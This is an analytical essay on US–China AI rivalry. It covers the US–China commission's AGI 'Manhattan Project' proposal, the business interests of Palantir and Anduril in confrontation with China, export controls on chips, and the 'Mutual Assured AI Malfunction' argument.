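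Kuiken's argument about the evidence was precautionary. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any moment and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His argument has some merit, because if being first matters as much as he believes, waiting for proof could be a serious mistake. But the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any technology that China might be pursuing in secret. His appeal to caution also suggests that the commissioners had no classified evidence of a Chinese AGI program, since he would hardly have needed to ask them to assume one if they had.

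His view gained partial support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model much closer to the leading American models than many in Washington had expected. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is the company's goal, but that does not show that the Chinese state is pursuing it. Kyle Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and cared more about putting AI to use.

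USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written by the commission's own staff, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of putting cheap open models into factories, robots and logistics networks. The data from that use could give China advantages that American companies would struggle to copy, even with models that score better on benchmarks. If the staff are right, much of the competition with China would remain undecided even if the United States won a race to AGI.

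### Jacob Helberg and the question of who wrote it

Helberg is the main link between the recommendation and industry. While serving on the commission, he was also a senior policy adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon and other customers. His Palantir job was public, but the commission did not mention in the recommendation that one of its members advised an AI company.

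In 2023 he also founded the Hill and Valley Forum with two venture capital investors, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett. The forum is an annual gathering in Washington where members of Congress meet technology executives and investors, and competition with China has been its central theme from the start. It gives companies access to lawmakers outside formal hearings, where witnesses testify in public and members of both parties can question them. The forum doesn't represent a single commercial position, however. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, spoke there in 2025 while his company was trying to keep its Chinese customers.

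Palantir had an indirect commercial interest in the AGI project. It does not train frontier models, so the largest contracts would presumably have gone to labs and cloud providers. But it sells software through which customers use other companies' models, and better models would make that software more useful, no matter who paid to develop them. Earlier that November, Palantir had announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon to bring Anthropic's models to defense and intelligence agencies.

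The timing counts somewhat in Helberg's favor, because he published *The Wires of War*, a book about technological conflict with China and other autocracies, in 2021, about two years before he joined Palantir.

In December 2024, three weeks after the report came out, Trump chose Jacob Helberg as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. The nomination required Helberg to file a public statement of his assets and an ethics agreement, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. In less than a year, he went from advising a contractor and Congress at the same time to running economic diplomacy, including the State Department's work with allies on AI supply chains. His move is a clear example of the revolving door between industry and government, but it does not show that he wrote the report's Manhattan Project recommendation.

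The best evidence on authorship points to Kuiken, who came from the Senate staff, not from a company. He claims to have raised the idea with his fellow commissioners, telling Axios about the moment "when I put this idea on the table". Nobody has publicly established who drafted the wording, whether anyone outside the commission suggested it, or how much the other members debated it. Ball's theory of a late insertion is consistent with Kuiken's account, but also with someone else having written it.

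The idea was already circulating. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had started an AGI-focused investment firm, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would end up running an AGI project. A month earlier, after Schumer had held a series of forums with AI executives, he and three other senators endorsed the spending target that Schmidt's commission had set for non-defense AI research. Industry may well have shaped how people around the US–China commission thought about AGI, even if no company drafted any of its recommendation.

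### The case that a crash program invites sabotage

The most developed objection came in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. All three also wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they asked how China would view an American Manhattan Project.

If the project succeeded and the United States controlled an AI far more capable than any person, it could gain a lasting military advantage, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear forces. If the engineers lost control of the system, it might threaten China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders could accept neither outcome, so they would have strong reasons to stop the project before it finished.

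China would also have the means to interfere with the project. Spies could steal the plans, and hackers could quietly corrupt a training run or cut the power to a data center. If those methods failed, China could threaten to strike the data center with missiles. A site large enough for the project would be hard to hide because it would need so much electricity and cooling. Washington would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

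*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a government that openly bids for dominance will probably get neither dominance nor safety. It recommends that each side deter the other from such a bid and make clear in advance what would trigger a response. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and building more chips and drones at home. Telling each other their red lines would open a channel between the two governments, though this would not in itself be détente.

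The argument has weak points. Deterrence needs a visible threshold, but AI improves gradually, so a rival might attack too early or notice too late. Sabotage might delay a training run by only a few weeks if engineers spread it over several sites and keep copies of their work. Attacking a data center on American soil could also start a war, so Beijing has good reason to hold back, which makes the threat less believable.

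Private American labs were already trying to build AGI, and Kuiken had in mind contracts with existing companies, so his project would not have needed a single central site. The added danger of provoking China would have come mostly from the government's declared aim. A rival state can more easily tolerate a lab that says it wants to cure diseases than a Pentagon priority program with the word "racing" in its founding text. That seems a fair reason to avoid the recommendation's language, even for someone who doubts that sabotage would work.

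Schmidt and Wang both had money at stake. Schmidt had AI investments and a drone company, and Wang's company, Scale AI, supplied training data to labs and the military. Ball had named Scale AI among the companies whose services the government could claim first, so Wang was arguing against a program that might have become a large customer, which is modest evidence of sincerity. But the program might also have merged the labs or put the Pentagon in charge of them, and owners of private AI companies have reason to dislike that. The strategy also favors a domestic drone industry, which would suit Schmidt. Both men had financial reasons to argue either way, so their holdings are weak evidence of why they took the side they did.

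### From AGI to chips

Congress did not take up the central proposal. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, but did not fund a race to build AGI.

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. Its priorities included nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, but not AGI. Within a month, two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, had signed agreements to take part. These companies thus gained a place in a national AI project, but not in the race to AGI that the commissioners had proposed. There's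 no sign that the commission's report inspired the order, which came a year later from an administration with its own AI plans.

All 12 members of the commission approved its 2025 report, which made 28 recommendations. The public ones on chips, biotechnology, quantum computing and manufacturing do not repeat the call for an AGI program. One further recommendation, on US–China competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commissioners revived the idea there.

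USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to quantum computing. It includes a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant federal funding. The commissioners justified the goal by presuming that China is actively racing to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This is Kuiken's precautionary argument, but here the commissioners openly call it a presumption. They had traveled to southern California that year to learn about quantum technology from companies and universities. That is a sensible way to study a hard subject, but the companies also stood to gain from the funding.

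The commissioners wanted tracking technology in exported AI chips, an idea Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had also put forward. They also proposed moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could not buy the most powerful chips but could rent time on them through the cloud. The rentals would fall under a license exception that required sellers to identify their customers and report suspicious activity.

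The plan would divide the industry. Cloud companies would gain Chinese customers, while Nvidia would lose direct sales in China, though it could make up part of the loss by selling more chips to cloud companies. Beijing would get a narrow kind of freer trade, because Washington could cut off a Chinese cloud customer much more easily than it could recover a chip.

By the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, 2026, Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair. Its chapter on AI covers China's effort to control the whole supply chain "from wafer to weights". *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commissioners attribute China's shortage of computing power largely to US export controls. They also found Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia.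 The Commerce Department issued rules against the practice the same week. The 2025 plan would have permitted remote access under supervision, so the objection is to remote access without US government approval.

If the controls explain the gap, loosening them would narrow it, so freer chip trade is the form of détente the commission most clearly resists. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that one new proposal would require exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. That would still leave room for sales when supply is plentiful. Another proposal would require independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone could use Chinese open-weight models for certain sensitive purposes, including critical infrastructure. Whatever the security merits, American labs that charge for their models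 would face less competition from free Chinese ones in those markets.

Trump landed in Shenzhen on the day of publication, and Xi met him at the airport. Yet none of the proposals in Radio Free Asia's summary concerns the AI talks that the two governments had agreed on in September. Schmidt's commission had wanted to talk to Beijing even though its members included cloud executives, so having executives on a commission is a poor guide to whether it will favor talks.

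## Palantir's government business and its argument for racing China

Palantir Technologies, which Jacob Helberg advised while he served on the USCC, took in $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026. Its executives have argued for years that the United States must not slow its military AI while China builds its own. Palantir's software runs on other companies' models, so limits on those models would affect Palantir less directly than they would affect the labs.

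### What Palantir sells

Palantir started in 2003 with counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies and later took on commercial customers. It had 954 customers at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, the *Form 10-K*. Carmakers, oil companies, health agencies and special forces use its software.

Gotham, Palantir's platform for military and intelligence work, and Foundry, which all its commercial customers use, both organize a customer's data into a map that Palantir calls an ontology. An army may keep its truck records in one database, its fuel records in another and its road reports in a third. In the ontology, each truck is a single object with a location, a fuel level and a driver, and an officer can view and reassign it on one screen.

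In 2023 Palantir added its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects a customer's data to large language models trained by other companies. For example, if an officer asks which engineers could reach a damaged bridge by morning, AIP gives the model the records the officer is allowed to see and tools such as a route planner. The model then drafts a movement order, which the platform can hold until a person approves it. Customers can choose between commercial models and open-weight ones that run on their own computers. The Information reported in March 2026 that Palantir's customers had used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large amounts of classified data.

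Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon program that Google left in 2018. It combines satellite images, drone video and other sensor data to mark possible targets and help officers decide what to strike. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level of command.

The Army also has an enterprise agreement with Palantir, which lets many of its offices order software under one set of terms. The market-news report *Palantir Beats Q3 Estimates, Secures $10 Billion Army Contract* gives the agreement's value in its title, but that figure is a ceiling and does not guarantee any particular amount of revenue. If the Army spent all $10 billion evenly over ten years, Palantir would receive $1 billion a year, compared with the $8.5 billion in total revenue it expects for 2026. Many of Palantir's contracts also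 let the customer cancel at any time, and the law bars federal agencies from exercising contract options more than a year ahead.

### How much of the revenue depends on China

Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $2.313 billion for the three months to September 30, 2026, almost double that of a year earlier. The table compares the two quarters, using 2025 figures from The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026). The 2025 total is calculated from Palantir's growth rate, and revenue from abroad is the remainder.

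| Source of revenue | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $486 million (41%) | $953 million (41%) |
| US commercial | $397 million (34%) | $984 million (43%) |
| Outside the United States | about $300 million (25%) | $376 million (16%) |
| Total | about $1.18 billion | $2.313 billion |

Palantir announced that its revenue from American companies had overtaken its revenue from the US government. It still relied on the government for the same share of its total revenue, because federal revenue and total revenue both grew by 96 percent. The US commercial business's share grew because the share from customers abroad shrank.

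US government revenue is 41 percent of Palantir's total, which is an upper bound on the federal part of its exposure share. The true figure must be lower, because not every federal purchase is a response to China. Palantir sells to public health agencies, and its lobbyists have pressed Congress on pandemic preparedness and on software for the organ transplant network. Its counterterrorism work began long before Washington became preoccupied with China. Palantir does not break down its government revenue by mission, so any closer estimate is guesswork. If military and intelligence customers provide three-quarters of the federal revenue, and a third of what they buy depends on rivalry with China, the federal part of the exposure share is about 10 percent.

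Some revenue outside the federal count could also depend on rivalry with China. Allied governments buy Palantir's software, and the company has partnerships in shipbuilding, where many orders come from the Navy. Adding all foreign revenue would raise the upper bound to 57 percent, but that would include sales to health administrators in Britain and supply-chain managers in South Korea.

Shareholders have more at risk than these percentages suggest. On June 30, 2025, outside investors' shares were worth about $299 billion, more than 65 times Palantir's 2025 revenue. That valuation depends on many years of growth, including growth in military orders.

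In its annual report, Palantir warns investors that the US and other governments may cut their budgets, change their spending priorities or delay contract awards. The summary of these risks does not mention better relations with China, which is unsurprising. Companies also list almost every risk they can think of in such sections, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

In the report, Palantir describes geopolitical tension as both a threat to its business and a source of sales. It lists such tension with pandemics and terrorism as a risk, and says the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East can make customers uncertain about large purchases. But it also says global conflicts have convinced many customers that they cannot wait years for new software, and that more of them are buying Palantir's as a result.

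### The case against slowing down

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued for developing military AI in a *New York Times* essay in July 2023, four months after the open letter that asked labs to pause work on new models. He accepted that even the people who build large language models do not fully understand them, and he wanted battlefield software to stay subordinate to its human operators. But he said America's adversaries would not stop to debate the ethics of military AI, so engineers who refused to work on weapons would leave that work to governments with fewer scruples. He also argued that a country negotiates best when it can credibly threaten force.

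Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, used the argument for racing China to criticize Pentagon procurement. In *The Defense Reformation*, a manifesto he published days before the 2024 election, he said the United States had already lost deterrence. His evidence included Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's militarization of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. He blamed a system in which a single government buyer buys from a few specialized contractors, and he wanted programs to compete. He made many of the same points to the Senate Armed Services Committee in early 2025.

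Karp's view had changed little by July 2026. He told Fox Business that the US would have to regulate AI, but asked whether it would do so "in a way where we win" (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp warns US not to copy Europe's AI regulations*, 2026). He rejected having no rules at all, but also rejected European rules, which he said kept companies like his out.

The argument is most persuasive when applied to a war over Taiwan. China's leaders are unlikely to invade unless they expect to win quickly. A quick victory would look less likely if American forces could find and hit an invasion fleet within hours, and software like Maven could help them do this faster. A promise to pause such work would also be very hard to verify, because targeting code, unlike missile launchers, can't be seen by satellite. A country that kept its promise while its rival cheated might not find out until the fighting started.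 Military strength can help diplomacy, too. The United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and in 1987 Moscow signed a treaty that eliminated that class of missile on both sides.

Karp's claim that adversaries will carry on is mainly an argument against the United States pausing alone and asking nothing in return. They might behave differently if each side's restraint depended on the other's. Compliance would still be difficult to check, but how difficult depends on the agreement. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center much more easily than they could examine the code in a missile battery.

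Faster targeting also creates a risk that proponents of the deterrence argument tend to omit. If each country can destroy the other's forces within hours, both have a reason to strike first in a crisis and to let software act before anyone has checked its output. Schmidt's commission wanted Palantir-style software in the military but also proposed talks with Beijing about this kind of escalation.

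Sankar's examples don't show that deterrence has failed generally. The United States had not threatened war over Crimea or the Spratlys, and China has not invaded Taiwan, which American forces in the Pacific are mainly there to prevent. It is also hard to see how buying software better would have stopped Russia in Crimea or China in the Spratlys. The Pentagon may well need to buy software differently, but that conclusion doesn't depend on his account of deterrence.

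### Hiring, lobbying and a foundation

The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (February 2025) is the most detailed account of Palantir's work in Washington. Palantir's annual spending on lobbying rose from about $1 million in 2016 to about $5.8 million in 2024. In the last quarter of 2023 it spent nearly $2.6 million, more than Northrop Grumman, a much larger contractor. Palantir lobbied mostly on defense and other spending bills, but also on subjects such as AI regulation.

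Palantir's direct election spending is small by comparison. The Employees of Palantir Technologies Inc. PAC spent about $42,000 between January and July 2026, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). That total excludes personal donations by founders and executives.

Palantir has also hired many people known for hawkish views on China. The most prominent is Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on competition with China and became head of Palantir's defense business after leaving Congress in April 2024. That same month, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, rejected détente in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. Gallagher had held similar views throughout his time as chair.

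Matthew Turpin, who handled China policy at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, has advised Palantir since 2019. He says the United States is in a cold war with China, and in 2024 he complained that American defense spending had stagnated. Jamie Fly, a former adviser to Marco Rubio, joined the company in 2023.

In 2023 the company set up the Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy and International Affairs. It held a conference on AI in warfare in May 2024 and launched a journal, *The Republic*, that July. In the first issue, Helberg called AI the pivotal technology in competition with China and urged the government and Silicon Valley to work together. The Tech Transparency Project argues that paying for conferences and papers lets Palantir create an echo chamber for ideas that suit its business. The foundation describes itself as nonpartisan and says it plans to support research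 and fellowships.

Palantir did not respond to the group's findings, but its filings and its executives' writings contain a different explanation. The company says its main competitor is the software that customers try to build themselves. Its annual report cites a US military department that spent more than $1 billion on a system it never received. A 1994 law requires the Army to properly consider commercial products, and in 2016 Palantir successfully sued it for planning to develop an intelligence system without doing so. That history gives Palantir an ordinary reason to hire people who understand military purchasing and to lobby for changes to it. Some of the work also requires security clearances, which former officials are more likely to have.

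Palantir's software may be better than anything the Pentagon would build, and fear of China may also help the company sell it. Palantir's lobbying budget is modest, at about 0.2 percent of its 2024 revenue, but lobbying costs little compared with the value of the contracts it can affect.

The watchdog's best evidence linking Palantir's money to policy advice about China involves Wendy Anderson, a Palantir executive and former Pentagon official who sat on an Atlantic Council commission on defense innovation. The commission's final report, in January 2024, listed Palantir as a corporate sponsor. The commissioners urged the Pentagon to make it easier for technology companies to sell to the military, and asked Congress for $250 million for technologies that would help deter China. The sponsorship was public and other companies also stood to gain, but Palantir was helping to pay for advice that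 favored its own business.

The evidence about Maven is more circumstantial. Joseph Larson worked on AI policy and strategy at Palantir for four years before joining the Pentagon in 2016, where he became deputy chief of Project Maven. Two months after he left in 2019, news emerged that Palantir had won a Maven contract. The timing looks bad, but the Tech Transparency Project offers no evidence that Larson steered the contract to his former employer. The Pentagon was also looking for suppliers because Google had left the project.

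Karp is open about the overlap between his politics and his business. He backed Kamala Harris in 2024 and praised the Trump administration's cost-cutting program after the election. On an earnings call, he told investors that "whatever's good for America will be good for Americans and very good for Palantir". He may sincerely believe this, and the belief also suits his business interests.

### Palantir's defense of open-weight models

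When Palantir prepared to go public in 2020, it told investors that it did not seek business with the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China. The company could therefore support almost any restriction on Chinese technology without losing a customer there. Yet in July 2026 it urged the Trump administration not to ban open-weight models, while officials were worried about Chinese ones.

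The administration had reportedly revived a proposal to ban Chinese models that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, and he threatened sanctions if the developers had stolen intellectual property. Four days after the report of a possible ban, Palantir and 24 other organizations signed a public letter on open-weight AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

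Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. The signers asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and warned against "premature restrictions on open models". They admitted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Bessent's remark about watermarks concerned much the same practice. The signers wanted the government to pursue unlawful copying through narrower legal measures rather than broad limits on the technique.

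Palantir had good commercial reasons to sign. Cheaper models lower the cost of using AIP, and customers who can choose among many models have a greater need for software to manage them. The company now advertises its own fine-tuned open-weight models, and that summer it expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom models for US government agencies. At the same time, Karp was attacking the closed labs' prices, saying that many of his clients were "enraged" at paying for AI by the token, the unit of text labs bill by, without getting enough value. In NDTV Profit's *Palantir CEO Karp Slams Anthropic, OpenAI Token Pricing* (2026), he also warned against underestimating how fast China was advancing.

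If only Chinese models had been banned, Palantir could still have used American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. That model scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Palantir could have supported a narrow ban and accepted somewhat weaker models. Its public position was about open weights in general, so it doesn't show whether the company would defend Chinese models specifically.

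Even so, the episode is evidence that Palantir does not support every hard line on China, since it opposed a type of restriction that some officials wanted on security grounds. The episode is weaker evidence that the company puts principle above profit, because its profits and its stated belief in open competition both favored the same policy.

### What détente would cost Palantir

Palantir would lose no business from an incident channel or a pledge that only people may launch nuclear weapons. A wider rule that a person must approve every strike could help the company, because AIP includes human review and records of who approved what. A ban on AI-assisted targeting would hurt its business, because it would prohibit much of what the military uses Maven for.

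Shared testing would cost Palantir little, and the company already sells tools for evaluating models. Freer trade in chips would bring it no sales in China under its current policy. Free movement of open-weight models could save it money if its government customers were willing to use Chinese ones.

Slower frontier development would hurt Palantir less than the labs. Karp says that open-weight models sometimes serve his customers better than frontier ones. If he is right, Palantir could keep growing for some time by connecting existing models to more organizations. A long slowdown would probably hurt it more, because customers buy AIP partly in the expectation that the models will improve. Verified limits on the computing power that goes into a model would have similar effects. Limits on military software would hurt the company much more, and the Pentagon would probably resist any inspection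 of the data centers that run its classified systems.

Palantir would lose the most if US–China relations improved so much that Congress stopped preparing for a war in the Pacific. If purchases for that preparation made up 10 percent of Palantir's revenue and the government cut them by 25 percent, the company would lose 2.5 percent of its revenue, or about $58 million per quarter. By comparison, its revenue grew by about $385 million from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

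## Anduril's weapons business and a conflict over Taiwan

Anduril Industries, a California company founded in 2017, builds weapons, and Taiwan's army already has some of them. In September 2026 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that President Trump's delay in approving arms for Taiwan was affecting the company's business there. Trump was holding the arms back as a bargaining chip with Beijing, so an easing of tension was already costing Anduril money.

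### Building weapons before anyone orders them

Anduril's products run on Lattice, command software that combines data from many sensors and lets a few people direct many machines. When a small hostile drone approaches, according to Globes' *Israel in talks to buy drone interceptors from Anduril*, Lattice classifies it from radar, optical and infrared data, an operator authorizes a launch, and an interceptor called Anvil guides itself to the target. Anduril also makes Barracuda cruise missiles, robot submarines, Altius drones that can carry a warhead into a target, and Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters.

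Arms makers usually wait for an order before developing a weapon. On a typical development program, the Pentagon sets the requirements and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, so the contractor risks little of its own money. Luckey and the investor Trae Stephens, now Anduril's chairman, wanted instead to design products in-house and sell them off the shelf, as Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal* recounts. Under this model, Anduril keeps more of the profit from products that sell but bears the loss on any that don't.

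This makes Anduril unusually dependent on forecasts. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a missile factory and earns $200,000 on each missile. The factory pays for itself in five years if the Pentagon buys 1,000 missiles a year, but takes twelve and a half years if it buys 400, and the missile may be obsolete by then. Investors have to judge which number is more likely before any contract exists.

Anduril took a risk in 2024 when it decided to build its first Arsenal factory with money from a $1.5 billion funding round. TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* connects the plan to the Pentagon's wish for large numbers of uncrewed systems in a war with a "peer" state, which in practice means China or Russia. The company has hedged a little, since workers at the Ohio factory can easily move the equipment on the Fury line to make other products, according to Cushman in *Anduril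 looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale*. But Senator Ruben Gallego said at a 2026 conference that the annual defense act still did not signal demand strongly enough for industry to invest, the Reagan Foundation (2026) reports. Because Anduril has invested without certain demand, it has reason to promote its forecast of war as well as its weapons.

### Revenue, valuation and contracts

Anduril is private and does not publish accounts as Palantir does. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told investors that revenue had more than doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anduril raises $5B in Series H funding, valuation soars to $61B*. The May 2026 funding round valued the company at $61 billion, double its valuation in June 2025. In October, Anduril let employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $90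 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. That is about 41 times its 2025 revenue.

Two large awards became public on October 6, 2026. One was an Army contract to extend a new command network, built on Lattice, to more units. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that I Corps, which is responsible for operations in the Pacific, will get the network first. Even at its ceiling, the contract would average $360 million a year, about a sixth of Anduril's 2025 revenue. *White House, Anduril announce plans for new 'software-defined' shipyard* (Harper, 2026) describes the other award, a Navy contract for Arsenal-2, a Maryland shipyard that will help build attack submarines.

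The table sets these beside some of the company's other programs. Contracts rarely name an enemy, so the last column is a judgment.

| Program | Buyer, date and value | Main conflict behind the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Altius drones | Taiwan; US approvals for about $300 million (June 2024) and $1.1 billion (December 2025) | Taiwan |
| Arsenal-2 shipyard | US Navy; up to $2.9 billion (October 2026) | China, at sea |
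| Ghost Shark robot submarine | Australian navy; A$1.7 billion over five years (September 2025) | China, at sea |
| Fury uncrewed jet | US Air Force; first flight in October 2025 | China |
| Army command network | US Army; up to $1.8 billion over five years (October 2026) | None in particular, though a Pacific unit comes first |
| Roadrunner interceptors | Pentagon; about $250 million, including jammers (October 2024) | Drone attacks in the Middle East |
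| Barracuda-500 missile | Poland (2026), with separate plans for production in Taiwan | Russia and Taiwan |
| Surveillance towers | US Customs and Border Protection (from 2020) | Security on the Mexican border |

The United States and Britain have sent Anduril's Altius drones to Ukraine, but the war there has mattered more to the company because it persuaded other governments that they needed cheap drones in large numbers.

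### From the manifesto to Taipei

Anduril set out its doctrine in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022), published in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The manifesto began with the war and the lost hope that Russia and China would become more liberal. Luckey said on a podcast that a Tesla contained more AI than any US military vehicle. The manifesto laid much of the blame on budgeting rules that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the early 1960s. It says that he wanted efficiency and predictability and created a "labyrinth" of rules (reproduced in Acquisition Talk, *Anduril releases mission document*, 2022).

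In December 2024 Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, made a similar case to the House committee on competition with China. He had earlier run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he knew how Congress buys weapons. Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, told members that the arms industry had failed to keep up with rival powers and with advances in cheap robotics and AI. The proposed remedy had stayed much the same, while the emphasis had moved from Russia to China. This may mean Anduril's leaders care most about how the Pentagon buys weapons, that they can tie their case to whichever threat worries Congress, or both.

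In a speech in Taipei on September 19, 2026, Luckey said Taiwan could not rely on convincing China's leaders that an invasion would fail, because they could very probably land troops if they accepted enormous losses. He wanted China's leaders to expect that a successful landing would only begin a war lasting years or even decades, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Sea mines, uncrewed craft and missiles hidden in shipping containers would make the crossing as dangerous as possible.

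Ukraine both supports this argument and shows its limits. Russia invaded in 2022 expecting a short war and got a long one, but the prospect of a long war deters only an attacker who expects one. Beijing also needs some assurance that it won't lose Taiwan for good by holding back, and weapons can't provide that. A fast buildup could tempt China to attack before the weapons arrive.

A strategy of prolonged war also uses up many drones and missiles, which suits Anduril because it mass-produces both. United Daily News reports that Anduril and Taiwan's state weapons institute signed a memorandum in September 2025 to make the Barracuda-500 together on the island. Luckey (2026), in *Defense revolution is underway*, wrote that his company had brought more than 15 Taiwanese suppliers into its supply chain within a year and that its spending with local suppliers would be 15 times that of 2024. He gave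 no dollar figure, so the 2024 spending may have been small.

### China's sanctions and a stalled arms sale

China has sanctioned Anduril's leaders twice, both times in response to arms sales to Taiwan. In July 2024, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior Executives* (2024) froze any assets the company held in China and barred Schimpf and two other executives from entering the country. In December 2025, the ministry's *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) sanctioned Luckey and three businesses that Anduril had bought, and forbade anyone in China to deal with them.

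Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) described the second round of sanctions as largely symbolic. US law already barred Anduril from selling arms to China, so the company had no Chinese sales to lose and has no Chinese customers to give it a reason to want better relations.

Trump's delay has probably hurt Anduril more. After a summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Luckey said in September that his Taiwan business "would be in a different place" if the package were moving forward, according to Chronicle.lu's *Defence Firm Anduril Says US Delay on Taiwan Arms Sales Affecting Its Business* (2026). He would not say which of his products were waiting. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up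 To' Trump* lists Patriot missiles, an air defense radar and an automated command system among the items, and the first two come from other companies. But Luckey also said a stalled package holds up progress in other areas. Trump had still not approved it by mid-November.

Luckey said he had discussed the sales with Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In public he was sympathetic to the president. He acknowledged that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that technology companies need, and said Trump had to weigh the effect on American consumers. He described the case for delay more fairly than one might expect from an arms seller, but Anduril depends on federal orders and so has good reason not to attack the president.

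Luckey also has an advisory role. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose him, Elon Musk and former House speaker Newt Gingrich to help lead Project Meridian, a study of the weapons the United States may need in the coming decades. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich?*, the study is due on January 28, 2027, and covers AI, autonomy and robotics. Anduril sells products in all three fields. *The Guardian* pointed out this conflict of interest, according to Calea Europeană's *Hegseth l-a desemnat pe Elon Musk să coordoneze un proiect al Pentagonului*.

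The Army and Navy awards came six days after the appointment. Contracts of that size take months to prepare, so the timing is poor evidence of favoritism, and Schimpf has said that Anduril wins "based on the merits". The study matters more for the future, because Luckey's interest is concentrated in one company whose business depends on forecasts of this kind. Schmidt had small stakes in dozens of AI companies when he led his commission. The Pentagon plans to publish the report, so outsiders will at least be able to compare its recommendations with Anduril's catalog.

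### Limits on models and limits on weapons

Proposals for AI arms control often conflate two kinds of limit in which Anduril has very different stakes. Limits on frontier models restrict how developers train the largest general systems, usually by capping computing power, while limits on weapons restrict what a machine may do on the battlefield, regardless of the size of its model.

A drone's vision software has to run on a small chip on board and keep working when an enemy jams the radio, so it cannot be very large. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power needed to train a model at:

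training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Training a hypothetical targeting model with 100 million parameters on a trillion units of data would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The Biden administration's reporting rule for frontier models, which Trump has since revoked, started at 10²⁶ operations, more than 160,000 times as many. A cap near that level would not affect a drone that used this model.

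Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership in December 2024 to use OpenAI's models to help operators make sense of data about incoming drones, and they justified the work partly by the race with China. It is unclear whether any system now in service uses those models. If some do, slower frontier development would delay improvements but would not take away the models Anduril already has. Lattice was also tracking drones before the partnership began. A long slowdown would matter more for planning and intelligence. *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025) discusses how AI can help commanders sort through enormous amounts of information.

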